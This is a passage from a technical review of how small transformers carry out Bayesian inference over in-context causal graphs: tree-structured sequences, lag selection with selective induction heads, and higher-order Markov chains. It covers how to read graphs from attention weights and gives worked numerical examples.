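For a more precise measure, the researchers average the negative logarithm of the attention on the true parent. The trained network scored 0.95, against 0.35 for exact Bayesian model averaging, which correspond to geometric mean attention of about 0.39 and 0.71. A network that ignored the examples and attended evenly to all earlier tokens would score about 1.28, or 1.42 if the average leaves out the first token. By this measure the trained network is closer to ignoring the examples than to using them perfectly, which the six plots don't show. This may be because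 the measure heavily penalises a few confident mistakes, or because the three idle heads leave the second layer with less evidence.

The network came much closer to exact averaging when the researchers fixed the first layer to its hand-built form. They trained networks with between 1 and 20 examples per prompt, on 15-token sequences from a ten-letter alphabet, and tested each with different numbers of examples. The loss was mostly close to the Bayesian loss and fell towards zero as the number of test examples grew. This suggests that the second layer learns well and that the first layer accounts for much of the shortfall, although the two experiments also differ in alphabet and sequence length.

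Networks trained with fewer examples came closer to the Bayesian result across the test sizes. Wei and colleagues don't explain why. A plausible reason is that, with many examples, even a rough version of log π identifies the parent almost every time, so refining it would barely reduce the loss.

### Reading the rule from the weights

The tree cannot appear in these weights, because the first layer gives more weight to the same position in an earlier example whatever the tree, and the second layer's matrix relates letters, not positions. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) draws the same distinction for time series. It describes attention as a set of dependencies that change with the input, whereas conventional methods estimate fixed graph weights.

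Averaging attention over many inputs revealed the graph in Nichani and colleagues' standard transformer, but it would erase the graph here. Each earlier token is the parent equally often across prompts, so token h's average attention to each of them would be close to 1/(h − 1), as if h were a root. The edges are visible only in the attention pattern on a single prompt or in an average over prompts with the same tree.

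A reader can still recover the rule from the weights by normalising their columns. Each row of a second-layer block stands for a parent's letter and each column for a child's letter. Wei and colleagues trained this block, with the output matrix fixed, in a network with a 20-letter alphabet, 50 tokens per sequence and three examples. When they normalised the columns of both the trained block and π, the error between them was 0.028. When they instead applied softmax to each row of the block and compared the result with π, whose rows already sum to one, the error was 0.350. The error is the sum of absolute differences in a column or row, averaged over all columns or rows, so it lies between 0 for identical matrices and 2.

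The difference comes from an invariance of softmax. Suppose we add the same number to every entry in the column for child letter A. When token h is an A, every candidate parent's score rises by that number, and otherwise no score changes. Softmax compares the candidates for one child, so the addition cancels, and the attention pattern and the loss stay the same. Training therefore has no basis for favoring one such shift over another. Elhage and colleagues noted the same freedom in attention scores. There it applies to rows, and here it applies to columns, because each row of the attention pattern and each column of this matrix belongs to one child.

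Suppose that under a two-letter rule, an A has probability 0.9 after an A and 0.6 after a B. If training adds 1 to both entries of the column for A, row normalisation gives 0.96 and 0.80 instead of 0.9 and 0.6. Column normalisation gives 0.6 and 0.4 with or without the shift. The ratio of these two numbers shows that an A is 1.5 times as likely after an A as after a B, but the numbers themselves are not transition probabilities, because the attention depends only on such ratios.

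Adding a constant to a row changes the attention, because it favours every candidate that holds a particular letter. This effect disappears only when the letter frequencies are stationary and there are many examples, since all candidates then hold that letter about equally often. Wei and colleagues prove both cases.

The output matrix produces a distribution over the next letter. Here, by contrast, a constant added to a row cancels in the final softmax, so row normalisation is correct. The network thus stores the same rule in two places, which have to be read differently.

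Because each row of π sums to one, the column ratios can also determine the rule itself. In the two-letter case, each row gives one equation in the two unknown column factors, and the only solution restores 0.9 and 0.6. This method is not in the paper. It also works for a larger alphabet if the matrix of exponentiated weights is invertible, though it could amplify training errors.

The column match also held for other alphabet sizes, with errors of 0.035 for 10 letters, 0.047 for 30 and 0.048 for 50. For 20 letters, the error rose to 0.137 when the output matrix was also trained, although that run had half as many training steps.

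Wei and colleagues then compared the weights with log π directly, without softmax. They first removed the column shifts that best fitted the known rule, so the comparison tests the match but could not recover an unknown rule. More than 90% of the entries differed from log π by less than 0.01 of the norm of the whole matrix. This is a loose standard for 50 letters, because the norm of a 50 by 50 matrix is 50 times the size of a typical entry (its root mean square). An entry could therefore be off by almost half the typical size and still meet the standard. For ten letters, the limit is a tenth of the typical size.

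The largest errors were at transitions whose probability is almost zero. The logarithm of one such probability was about −40, while the weights start near zero and change little for pairs that almost never occur. With up to 50,000 training steps, the weights kept moving towards these values. The errors have little effect on the attention, since a score of −10 already excludes a candidate almost as completely as −40.

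Other transformer weights have similar freedoms. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) describes continuous families of weights and biases that all give the same outputs for the same inputs. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reviews results on when a network's function determines its parameters up to symmetries of the architecture. Anyone comparing trained weights with a theoretical prediction therefore has to work out which changes preserve the function, and compare only quantities that those changes do not affect. Here, a reader who used rows would have wrongly concluded that the network had not learned the rule. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) warns more broadly that inspecting individual weight matrices in isolation can mislead.

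### Other architectures

The main experiments use a simplified network that encodes position only as distances between tokens. Wei and colleagues repeated them with absolute positions, first in attention-only networks and then in a two-layer transformer with feed-forward layers, 128-dimensional vectors and an ordinary residual stream. These prompts had ten examples of five tokens from a five-letter alphabet, so each token had at most four candidate parents.

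In these networks, the second layer can attend to any of the 55 tokens in the prompt, including those in the examples. In the hand-built attention-only version, the true parent in the last sequence provably scores higher than any token in the examples, given stationary letter frequencies and enough examples. The hand-built network had a parent loss of 0.071, compared with 0.047 for exact averaging. In the trained networks, the tree appeared in the attention rows and columns for the last sequence. The networks with feed-forward layers learned this gradually over 5,000 steps, as their loss approached the Bayesian value.

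The first layers were less regular. The number of heads that copied letters from the examples varied, and most of the other heads spread their attention evenly and contributed almost nothing.

| Network | Tokens per sequence | First-layer heads that copied |
|---|---|---|
| Relative positions (main experiment) | 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Attention-only, absolute positions, random start | 5 | 5 of the 6 plotted |
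| Attention-only, separate codes for example and position | 5 | 5 of 10 |
| With feed-forward layers, 5 heads | 5 | 3 of 5 |
| With feed-forward layers, 10 heads | 5 | 4 of 10 |

If each of these heads fetches one example, a network with three of them uses only three of the ten examples. Under the copying rule, that would reduce the average odds for the parent over the grandparent from 220 to 1 to about 5 to 1. Counting heads gives only a rough estimate of how many examples the network uses, because one head in an attention-only network seemed to copy from several at once. The second layer's pattern can therefore mark the right parents even when the network uses much less evidence than the prompt contains.

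The "standard" transformer in this comparison also differs from an ordinary language model, which predicts each token from the position before it. Wei and colleagues' transformer predicts a token from the position that holds it, so they set the letter part of each query to zero to keep the answer out of the query. The same algorithm might still work in an ordinary language model, but token h's parent would appear in the row for position h − 1, and the readout would have to allow for that.

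Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, raise a more basic objection to work of this kind. When the generator defines a parent by its position, attention that tracks positions matches the generating process by design, so the match doesn't show whether the network represents anything about the process itself. They direct this argument at fixed dependencies such as those of Nichani and colleagues. Redrawing the tree for every prompt partly answers it, because no fixed position is right and the network must weigh evidence. But parents are still defined by position, and every example lists its tokens in the same order.

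In Mohammadpour and Franke's own task, a cause and its two effects appear in random order, so position does not reveal which token is the cause. They trained 45 two-layer transformers with one head per layer. An ideal predictor would also add log-odds here, with each effect contributing ±log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that an effect matches its cause. The researchers found a belief about the cause in the residual stream, so attention patterns alone would not have revealed it.

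### Why the match is inexact for continuous data

The two-layer algorithm relies on letters being one-hot codes, because a matrix can then assign any score to any pair of letters. Wei and colleagues also tried sequences of vectors, in which each vector is a rotated and shrunken copy of its parent plus Gaussian noise:

x_h = ρ Aᵀ x_parent + √(1 − ρ²) × noise,

where A is a rotation (more generally, an orthogonal matrix) and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the dependence. The logarithm of the probability density of x_h given a candidate x_j contains two terms that depend on the candidate:

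ρ/(1 − ρ²) × x_jᵀ A x_h − ρ²/(2(1 − ρ²)) × |x_j|².

An attention score has the form x_jᵀ W x_h, which can reproduce the first term but not the second. The researchers prove that no matrix W makes the network's attention equal the Bayesian probabilities for all such data. The second term penalises long vectors, and without it a candidate can get the highest score just by being large. In one dimension with ρ = 0.8, suppose the child is 1 and the candidates are 1.25 and 3. The first candidate predicts the child exactly, while the second predicts 2.4. The attention score is nevertheless higher for the second, at 6.67 against 2.78. With the penalty included, the first scores 1.39 and the second −1.33.

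The problem shrinks with more examples. Every vector in the sequence has the same distribution, so the summed penalties are nearly equal for all candidates and almost cancel in softmax, while the evidence from the first term keeps growing. This fits the experiments with ten-dimensional vectors, in which the trained networks fell clearly short of exact averaging with few examples but nearly matched it at around 20. The proof covers just the attention-only design, and a feed-forward layer could in principle supply the squared lengths.

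In a separate run with 20 examples of 20 tokens, the researchers also trained the first layer, starting its weights slightly in the direction of the hand-built solution. The parent loss still ended at 0.44, compared with 0.00 for exact averaging. The second layer's attention nevertheless matched the true trees in the three prompts that they plot.

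## A lag that changes between sequences: choosing among known graphs

In the previous section, the network had to find a separate parent for every token, and the graph could be any of hundreds of thousands of trees. D'Angelo and colleagues studied graphs that also change between sequences but come from a short list fixed throughout training. The weights can store the whole list, so the network needs the sequence only to choose a graph from it.

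### One unknown per sequence

For each sequence, the generator draws a lag k uniformly from a fixed set such as {1, 2, 3}. Each token depends on the token k steps back through a fixed transition rule. With lag 2, the tokens at odd positions form one Markov chain and those at even positions form another, which is why D'Angelo and colleagues call the data interleaved Markov chains. The generator draws the first few tokens, as many as the largest lag, independently from the stationary distribution, so they give no evidence about k.

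Choosing the lag is much easier for a network than ignoring this structure and counting which letter follows each combination of three letters. With five letters, counting would require estimating 625 probabilities from one sequence, which has only 128 tokens in the experiments. To choose the lag, the network can store the rule in its weights, and 125 of the 128 tokens provide evidence about which of the three lags the sequence uses. The best predictor is again Bayesian model averaging, this time with one probability for each lag.

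### The three-layer construction

D'Angelo and colleagues built by hand a three-layer disentangled transformer that solves this task. An example with the previous section's copying rule shows how it works. That rule uses ten letters and gives the parent's letter probability 0.55 and each other letter 0.05. Suppose the permitted lags are 1, 2 and 3, and the generator draws lag 2 and produces A B C B C B B B D B.

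The first layer scores each lag at each position. Its position block has a large positive number wherever one token lies 1, 2 or 3 steps before another, and a large negative number elsewhere. Its letter block holds log π. After softmax, each token attends only to the three candidates, in proportion to how probable each makes its letter:

p(i, k) = π(letter at i | letter k steps back) / Σᵣ π(letter at i | letter r steps back), with r running over the permitted lags.

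| Position | Letter | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 5 | C | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 6 | B | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 7 | B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| 8 | B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 9 | D | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | B | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Average | | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.22 |

A single row can be misleading. For example, token 7 did not copy its parent, and its letter happens to match the tokens one and three steps back, so its row favours the two wrong lags.

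The second layer averages these scores over the past. The first layer's output includes an average of position codes, so token 10's vector holds its three scores in the slots for positions 9, 8 and 7. Token 9's scores are in slots 8, 7 and 6. If one head averaged both tokens, slot 8 would mix token 10's score for lag 2 with token 9's score for lag 1. The construction avoids this by using three heads that each average every third token. At position 10, the first head averages tokens 10, 7 and 4, the second averages 9 and 6, and the third averages 8 and 5.

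The third layer predicts token 11. Its position block allows attention only to positions 10, 9 and 8, the possible parents of token 11 under lags 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Another set of weights, repeating every three slots, adds up the stored scores for each lag and multiplies the total by a constant β. In the example, lag 2 has the highest average, so the head copies the D at position 9, and the output matrix converts it into the rule's probabilities for a token whose parent is D.

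D'Angelo and colleagues call this circuit a selective induction head. It selects where to copy from using evidence accumulated over the whole sequence, whereas an ordinary induction head does so by matching the current token.

### The network's weights and the exact ones

Let m be the largest permitted lag and T the length of the sequence. The network and exact Bayesian averaging both predict with a weighted average of the rule's rows, one row for each lag. They weight lag k in proportion to these quantities, with i running from m + 1 to T:

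network: exp[ β/(T − m) × Σᵢ p(i, k) ]

exact: exp[ Σᵢ log p(i, k) ]

The exact formula normally contains π(letter at i | letter k steps back) instead of p(i, k). The two versions are equivalent because the denominator of p(i, k) is the same for every lag and cancels. The network therefore adds probabilities where the exact solution, Bayes' rule, adds their logarithms. It does so because the scores pass through the first layer's softmax before the second layer adds them.

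In the example, lag 2 has five matches and the other lags have two each. Every match multiplies the exact odds by 11, so lag 2 has a probability of 1,331/1,333, or 0.998. The network's weight on lag 2 is 0.93 if β is 10 and almost exactly 1 if β is 100.

One difference on short sequences is that the network divides by the number of scored tokens, so its confidence does not grow with the amount of evidence. With β at 100, a lead of 0.1 in the average score gives odds of about 22,000 to 1, whether the average covers two tokens or two hundred. D'Angelo and colleagues report that trained networks also learn large values of β, so the third layer's attention usually marks a single lag. The attention value should not be read as the probability of that lag.

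Second, a probability close to zero counts for much less in the network than in the exact calculation. Suppose there are two permitted lags and ten scored tokens. At nine of the tokens, p is 0.6 for lag 1 and 0.4 for lag 2, but at the tenth it is 0.001 for lag 1 and 0.999 for lag 2. The average p is 0.54 for lag 1 and 0.46 for lag 2, so a network with a large β chooses lag 1, although the exact odds are 26 to 1 in favour of lag 2.

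On long sequences, both methods should choose the true lag. For the network to do so, the expected average of p(i, k) must be highest at the true lag. D'Angelo and colleagues prove a version of this for two lags, assuming independent candidate tokens and scores without the denominator. With lags 1, 2 and 3, the candidates are independent only when the true lag is 3, since otherwise at least two of them belong to the same chain. They leave the general proof to future work, although their abstract describes convergence to the maximum-likelihood choice as proved.

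The test of the general claim used 12 lags between 1 and 30 and 1,000 random transition rules, with 1,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens for each rule and lag. The true lag had the highest expected score every time. This is good evidence that the claim holds for typical rules, but a random sample could miss unusual rules that break it.

### What each layer shows a reader

| Layer | Weights | Attention pattern on one sequence |
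|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every permitted lag, and the logarithm of the rule | Each row divided among the permitted lags |
| 2 | Diagonals three steps apart | The same on every sequence |
| 3 | Every permitted lag, shifted by one step | The lag that generated this sequence |

The first layer's position weights show the union of the possible graphs, so most tokens appear to have three parents. The weights alone cannot distinguish this case from one where every token depends on all three preceding tokens at once, but the third layer's pattern can help. If it moves from one lag to another between sequences, each token probably has only one of the three parents in any given sequence.

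One head in the second layer attends to tokens 0, 3, 6 and 9 steps back, which a reader could easily mistake for a graph with lag 3. The spacing depends on how many slots the scores need and doesn't change with the true lag.

In the third layer, each row shows the parent of the next token. With a lag of 2, row 10 attends to position 9 because token 9 is the parent of token 11. Taking token 9 as the parent of token 10 would give a lag of 1 instead. When the true lag is 1, each token attends to itself. Averaging this attention over many sequences would again produce the union of the possible graphs, because every lag is equally common.

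The first layer's pattern also contains the answer, but less visibly. Averaging the pattern along each diagonal within one sequence gives the bottom row of the earlier table, where lag 2 stands out. The later layers do essentially this calculation.

### What trained networks do

D'Angelo and colleagues trained three-layer networks on sequences of 128 tokens from a five-letter alphabet, with 256 new sequences per step. They compared the hand-built network with disentangled transformers and with standard transformers whose vectors had 64 or 128 entries. They plotted the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true next-token distribution and each network's prediction at each position in the sequence.

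With enough heads in the second layer, the hand-built network performed as well as choosing the most likely lag under the exact rule. Both kinds of trained network matched it. This held for the lag sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {1, 3, 4}. The standard networks matched it even with 64-entry vectors, which are too short to give every position its own slot.

The number of heads needed depends on both the number of lags and the gaps between them. For {1, 3, 4}, the construction needs four heads, because two tokens' scores overlap when they are one, two or three steps apart. For {1, 3}, neighbouring tokens' scores do not overlap, so two heads are enough. D'Angelo and colleagues also found a one-head solution for any two lags. Its third layer scores each lag by subtracting the other lag's total from its own, and the two candidate positions together hold the evidence from the whole sequence.

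For three lags, a hand-built network with only one second-layer head would use 42 of the 125 informative tokens, and trained networks with one head did better than this. With five permitted lags, adding second-layer heads improved performance up to five heads but not beyond. Even with one, two or three heads, the first and third layers had the expected patterns, but the researchers could not explain how the second layer fitted all the scores into fewer heads.

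The paper also compares attention maps for candidate lags {3, 5, 7}, on a sequence whose true lag was 3. The first and third layers of both trained networks looked nearly identical to the hand-built ones. The second layers differed in detail but still showed diagonal stripes. Further maps, for candidate lags {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3, 4}, include a sequence for each true lag, and the third layer's attention moves to the correct lag each time. These are visual comparisons on individual sequences, and the paper doesn't report how often a readout would recover the lag.

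### Two layers or three

D'Angelo and colleagues also trained two-layer networks on lags {1, 2, 3}, with one or three heads in each layer. None of the four combinations solved the task, and the researchers conclude that two-layer attention-only transformers cannot solve it. Their evidence is experimental and covers at most three heads per layer. Networks with more than three layers did no better than those with three.

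Wei and colleagues appear to disagree. They state in one sentence that a minor modification of their two-layer construction implements Bayesian model averaging for this "easier task". In an appendix, they contrast their setting, where each position can have a different parent, with one where the whole sequence shares a single lag. They also contrast their exact two-layer method with a three-layer one that approaches maximum likelihood only asymptotically. The comparison does not include the modified network, but one can be derived.

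For the lag task, each first-layer head would copy the letter a fixed number of steps back, with one head for each distance, instead of copying a letter from one example. The second layer would then compare the sequence with a copy of itself shifted by k steps. For each aligned pair of letters, it would add log π(later letter | earlier letter) to the score for lag k. A position block would restrict attention to the possible parents of the next token.

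In the ten-token example with the copying rule, this network would add log 0.55 five times and log 0.05 twice for lag 2, and log 0.55 twice and log 0.05 five times for lags 1 and 3. Softmax would then give lag 2 its exact probability of 0.998. The network avoids the approximation in the three-layer construction because it adds the logarithms before a softmax turns them into probabilities.

The drawback is that the first layer would need 125 heads to use all the evidence in a sequence of 128 tokens. If each letter had its own one-hot code, the copied letters would take up 625 entries per position, compared with 64 or 128 in the standard networks that D'Angelo and colleagues trained. With three heads, the network could use only the last three tokens as evidence about the lag.

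The two claims are compatible because D'Angelo and colleagues found that training small two-layer networks fails, while Wei and colleagues claim that suitable two-layer weights exist. D'Angelo and colleagues' experiments leave open whether training would find those weights in a network with enough heads.

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) gives a two-layer construction for part of a similar problem, in which the number of preceding tokens that matter (the chain's order) varies between sequences. The network computes the observed frequency of each continuation, which is needed to calculate the probability of each order. A lower-order chain is always a special case of a higher-order one, and Bayesian averaging favours the simpler chain when both fit. The choice between lags is different because every lag uses the same fixed rule, so none is more flexible than the others.

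The network's depth would also change where to look for the graph. In the two-layer version, the first layer would copy from every distance, so it would not reveal which lags are permitted. The second layer's position weights would mark the permitted lags, and its attention pattern would show which one generated the sequence.

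## Higher-order chains: the same predictions from different layers and heads

In a Markov chain of order k, each token depends on the k tokens before it, so the adjacency matrix has k diagonals of 1s. As in Nichani and colleagues' task with several parents, the graph is fixed but the transition rule changes with each sequence, so a network has to find earlier places where the last k tokens occurred and count what followed them. Transformers with different numbers of layers and heads can all do this and make the same predictions, but only some of them use a separate head for each parent.

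### One head for each lag

The easiest network to read is the two-layer one described earlier, with a first-layer head for each parent. In the version that *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* builds, head h copies the letter h steps back. In the second layer, each agreement at lag r adds β_r, the strength for that lag, to a candidate position's score.

In an order-2 example, the sequence so far is A B C A B A A B, which ends in A B. Tokens 3 and 6 (C and A) also follow A B, so their contexts match the current one at both lags. Token 8 follows A A, which matches only at lag 2, and the contexts of tokens 4, 5 and 7 match at neither lag. If both β values are 2, the network gives C a probability of 0.46, A 0.47 and B 0.07. If both are 5, C and A each get 0.498.

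With large β, the network counts only exact matches. A smaller β lets partial matches contribute, which helps when exact matches are rare. The paper compares this to Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a classical method that mixes estimates from longer and shorter contexts.

In this version, every row of the first layer's attention marks the parents of its own token, including the last row, which was an exception in Nichani and colleagues' network. However, the attention pattern does not show whether the prediction uses a marked lag. If β₂ were zero, the second head would still attend two steps back, but the letter it copied would not affect the prediction.

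Extra heads do little harm here. If a third head also attends one step back, its β adds to the first head's, and the predictions are the same as with one head and a larger β. Together, the heads still attend to exactly the right parents. A duplicate head is misleading only when it replaces one that is needed to recover the graph. Edelman and colleagues trained attention-only networks on order-2 chains with three heads per layer, one more than this solution requires. The networks reached the best possible predictions in stages, as on order-1 chains, but we can't tell from the loss whether the third head duplicated another.

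### Packing two parents into one head

A single head that attends equally to two parents loses their order. *Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with unequal weights. In its full proof, the weight triples with each step back, so for order 2 the head puts 0.25 on the preceding token and 0.75 on the one before it. The sequence A B then gives a mixture of three parts A to one part B, and B A gives the reverse. In general, the farthest letter outweighs all the others combined, so a reader could recover the letters one by one from the mixture.

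At each position, the network needs a mixture v of the k letters before that position and a mixture u of the k letters ending there. The final head compares u at the last position with v at every candidate position using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors after scaling each to length one. The table shows the scores for the example sequence next to those of the network with a head for each lag.

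| Candidate | Letter | Two letters before it | Separate heads: lags that agree | Packed head: cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | A B | 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | A | B C | 0 | 0.30 |
| 5 | B | C A | 0 | 0.30 |
| 6 | A | A B | 2 | 1.00 |
| 7 | A | B A | 0 | 0.60 |
| 8 | B | A A | 1 | 0.95 |

Both networks rank the two exact matches first. The packed network needs layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, to do this. Without it, the mixture for A A would be the longest vector. With mixture weights of 1 and 3, token 8 would then score 12, while an exact match would score 10.

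The packed scores are also much closer together. To weight an exact match about 150 times as heavily as token 8, the network with separate heads needs a β of 5, while the packed network has to multiply its similarities by about 97. The required multiplier grows quickly with the order. With a two-letter alphabet and an order of 8, a context of eight As and one that differs only in its latest letter have a similarity within 5 × 10⁻⁸ of 1, so the same 150-fold weighting requires a multiplier of about 100 million. The difference from 1 is about the size of the rounding error in the 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use. Rajaraman and colleagues estimate that each weight needs a number of bits proportional to log T + k, where T is the sequence length.

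Taking the largest entry from a packed head gives only the parent farthest back, so an order-2 chain would look like the lag-2 chains of the previous section. Accepting every entry above a cut-off works for low orders, but a cut-off of 0.05 never finds more than three parents, because the shares of the farthest parents approach 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and 2/81 as the order grows. Raw scores are more useful because they rise by log 3 (about 1.1) with each step back and then drop sharply beyond the last parent.

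### Three ways to build the second mixture

Rajaraman and colleagues use three layers with one head each. The first layer builds u, the second builds v and the third compares them. For order 2, the first layer puts 0.25 of its attention on the current token and 0.75 on the preceding token. So it attends to the parents of the next token, as the last layer of the lag-selecting network does.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) needs only two layers because it puts both mixtures in the first layer, with one head for each. For order 2, the two heads have their largest entries at lags 1 and 2, which happens to be the correct graph. For order 8, the largest entries are at lags 7 and 8. The network has two first-layer heads whatever the order, so the number of heads does not indicate the number of parents.

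The same paper then removes the head that builds u and has the feed-forward layers reconstruct it from v. In the example, the last position has the letter B and follows A A. Using weights of 1 and 3, the steps are:

1. The attention head builds v, which is one part A for the preceding token and three parts A for the one before, or 4A in total.
2. The feed-forward layers subtract a threshold from each letter's total (1 for order 2). Only the letter farthest back can stay positive, because the nearer letters never add up to more than the threshold. After normalisation, this leaves a one-hot code for the farthest letter, here an A.
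3. They compute u as the position's own letter, plus 3v, minus 9 times the farthest letter. This gives B + 12A − 9A = B + 3A, the same mixture that the missing head would have produced.

For order k, the 9 becomes 3ᵏ. The second attention layer then compares u and v as before.

Moving this work into the feed-forward layers makes the attention easier to read in one respect, because the single first-layer head marks exactly the k parents of each token. But its pattern no longer shows how the network builds u, and a reader still has to allow for several parents in one row. With feed-forward layers, attention could also show edges that are not in the graph. *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (2025) describes a result in which the first attention layer copies parent tokens and a feed-forward network then selects the relevant features. If a network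 copies more tokens than it uses, attention alone cannot show which ones it drops.

Packing also makes the networks small. For an order-8 chain over two letters and sequences of 128 tokens, the formulas in *What One Cannot, Two Can* give about 1.5 million parameters for Nichani and colleagues' network with eight heads, 5,325 for the three-layer network and 3,975 for the two-layer network with one head per layer. Most of the difference comes from the disentangled transformer's one-hot position codes and appended outputs. Rajaraman and colleagues' eight-head network, which uses relative positions, needs vectors of only 29 entries, compared with 15 for the packed networks.

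### Parents reached through other tokens

Extra attention layers can also replace extra heads without feed-forward layers or normalisation. In another construction by Rajaraman and colleagues, each layer has one head that divides its attention equally between the current token and one earlier token. The earlier token is one step back in the first layer, two in the second and four in the third. After the first layer, the vector two steps back also contains the letter three steps back, so the second layer doubles the number of letters that a position holds. Each later layer doubles it again, and a final layer compares contexts.

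The theorem gives the total number of layers as log₂(k + 1), rounded up, which appears to be one too few. For order 1, it gives one layer, but the paper's separate construction for that case uses two. For order 6, it gives three, which the paper's lower bound rules out. In the construction, log₂(k + 1) rounded up is the number of copying layers, and the comparison needs one more layer.

No single layer shows the whole graph in this network. For order 4, the three copying layers mark lags 1, 2 and 4, but none marks the parent at lag 3. Multiplying the layers' attention patterns reveals the indirect routes, but it gives a weight of 1/8 to the token itself and to each of the seven tokens before it, so lags 5 to 7 wrongly appear as parents. Orders 4 to 7 all use the same copying layers. The network stores the order only in the last layer's weights, which determine how many of the copied letters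 it compares.

For order 2, the product marks the tokens one, two and three steps back. The token three steps back is a grandparent, connected to the current token only through the two parents between them. Multiplying attention patterns therefore finds the tokens whose letters can reach a position, which may include ancestors that are not parents.

The next table compares the constructions for order 3, where the correct parents are at lags 1, 2 and 3. When a head divides its attention, the shares are listed in order of increasing distance.

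| Construction | Attention layers | Attention of the copying heads | Largest entry in each copying head |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head per parent | 2 | All on lag 1; all on lag 2; all on lag 3 | Lags 1, 2 and 3 |
| Packed, three layers | 3 | 0.08, 0.23, 0.69 on the token itself and lags 1 and 2; then the same on lags 1 to 3 | Lags 2 and 3 |
| Packed, two heads | 2 | The same two patterns, in one layer | Lags 2 and 3 |
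| Packed, one head and feed-forward layers | 2 | 0.08, 0.23, 0.69 on lags 1 to 3 | Lag 3 |
| Doubling | 3 | Half on the token itself and half on lag 1; then half on the token itself and half on lag 2 | Ties with the token itself |

### How small the network can be

Rajaraman and colleagues also prove limits on how small these networks can be. For one-layer transformers, they consider order-3 chains on three letters and require predictions within 1/(3T) of the exact counts, where T is the number of tokens. A network with H heads, vectors of d entries and p bits of precision must then satisfy 2pH + dp + 2 ≥ T/3, even if it has feed-forward layers and normalisation. With one head, 10 bits and 1,024 tokens, d must be at least 32, which is easy to satisfy. With 17 bits and 100,000 tokens, d must be at least 1,959.

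The limits for deeper networks cover only attention-only transformers, and they assume that attention in every layer except the last depends on positions, not letters. For a chain of order k, if the product of (heads + 1) over all layers except the last is k − 2 or less, the last layer cannot give its highest attention only to exact matches. With one head per layer, a two-layer network fails at order 4 and above, and a three-layer network fails at order 6 and above. A two-layer network needs at least k − 2 heads in its first layer, almost one per parent.

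The proof relies on a limit to how many independent combinations of letters a position can hold. If attention depends only on positions, each position's vector is a fixed weighted sum of letter vectors, and each first-layer head can add only one more independent sum. Comparing k letters without confusing some contexts requires at least k − 1 independent sums. Normalisation avoids this limit because it divides by a length that depends on the letters.

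These results restrict only the attention pattern, so a network could still predict well by another method. The assumption about positions was largely accurate for a network trained on order-1 chains, whose first-layer attention barely changed across 100 sequences. In networks trained on order-2 and order-3 chains, with as many heads as parents, the attention of some heads varied with the input. Rajaraman and colleagues suspect this happened because training had not finished.

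### What trained networks learn

Rajaraman and colleagues trained ordinary transformers with one head per layer on two-letter chains, averaging three runs for each order. Two layers were enough to learn order 4, and three were enough for order 8, the highest they tried. Both results exceed the attention-only limits, which suggests that normalisation and feed-forward layers help. Edelman and colleagues, by contrast, reported that single-head networks did no better than counting pairs. Rajaraman and colleagues emphasise that they trained their networks for long enough, but the difference could also come from the feed-forward layers, which Edelman and colleagues' networks lacked.

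These experiments measured the gap between the network's loss and the best possible loss. A small gap at order 8 is evidence that the network uses distant parents, but it does not show which of the constructions, if any, the network has learned.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* provides better evidence, with attention maps from two-layer networks that have one head per layer and were trained on two-letter chains of orders 1 to 3. For order 3, the first layer's average attention rises from lag 1 to lag 3 and then drops to zero, as in the packed construction. The largest entry in each row would give one of the three parents, and a suitable cut-off would give all three. The paper plots this average but reports no recovery rate, and averaging over sequences could hide differences between them. In the second layer, the attention on individual sequences closely resembles the pattern needed to count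 exact matches. It is unclear whether the feed-forward layers rebuild u as the construction describes. The construction needs two or three feed-forward steps in a row, while the GPT-2 design on which the trained networks are based normally has one block between attention layers.

Networks can also learn the readable solution. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* reports that trained transformers, including standard ones, learn the attention patterns of its construction, which uses one head per lag. The number of heads may therefore matter more than the data in determining which solution a network learns, though no experiment here varies the number of heads while tracking the graph.

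No theory yet explains why training would find a packed head. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that gradient descent learns the two-layer solution for order 1 in a simplified network, with a two-stage argument close to Nichani and colleagues'. For higher orders, it trains only the position scores of the head that builds v, fixes the head that builds u at its correct form, and still needs strong assumptions about the transition rules, such as that the chain behaves the same way when run backwards.

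None of these studies measures how accurately a readout recovers the graph as depth changes, and no other available study appears to. Such a test would involve training networks of different depths on the same chain and scoring the edges found by several readouts. More than one readout is needed because a readout that takes one parent from each head would score networks that pack several parents into one head too low, even when their attention marks every parent.

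## Brackets, trees and topics: data whose structure includes unobserved parts

In the cases so far, every parent was a visible token, so a table of token pairs could represent the whole graph. Suppose a hidden fair bit generates three visible tokens, each of which copies it with probability 0.9. Any two of the tokens agree 82% of the time and share 0.32 bits, although the generator sampled neither from the other. In a tree of visible tokens, the parent always shares the most information with its child. Here the third token shares the same amount of information with each of the other two, and neither is its parent. Attention can show at most which tokens belong together, because their hidden parent has no position to attend to.

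### Balanced brackets

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues studied Dyck languages, which consist of strings of balanced brackets. With round and curly brackets, `({})` is valid and `({)}` is not. The standard way to process such a string uses a stack, a list that gains an item at each opening bracket and loses its latest item when the matching bracket closes. The number of items on the stack is the depth.

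At each step the generator opens a bracket with probability q and otherwise closes one, except that it must open at depth 0 and close at a fixed maximum depth. A closing bracket must match the type of the last unmatched opening bracket, which may be one step back or twenty, depending on the string, so no fixed table of positions can describe the dependence. The stack of unmatched opening brackets never appears among the tokens.

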